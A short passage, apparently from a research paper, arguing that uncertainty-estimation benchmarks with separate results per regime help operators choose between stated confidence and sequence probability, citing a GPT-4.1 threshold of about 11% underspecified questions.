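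A benchmark that reports a separate result for each regime lets an operator choose a method more directly. For GPT-4.1, the choice between stated confidence and sequence probability depended on whether more than about 11% of the questions were underspecified. An operator could make such a choice by labelling a sample of real questions with their source of uncertainty.
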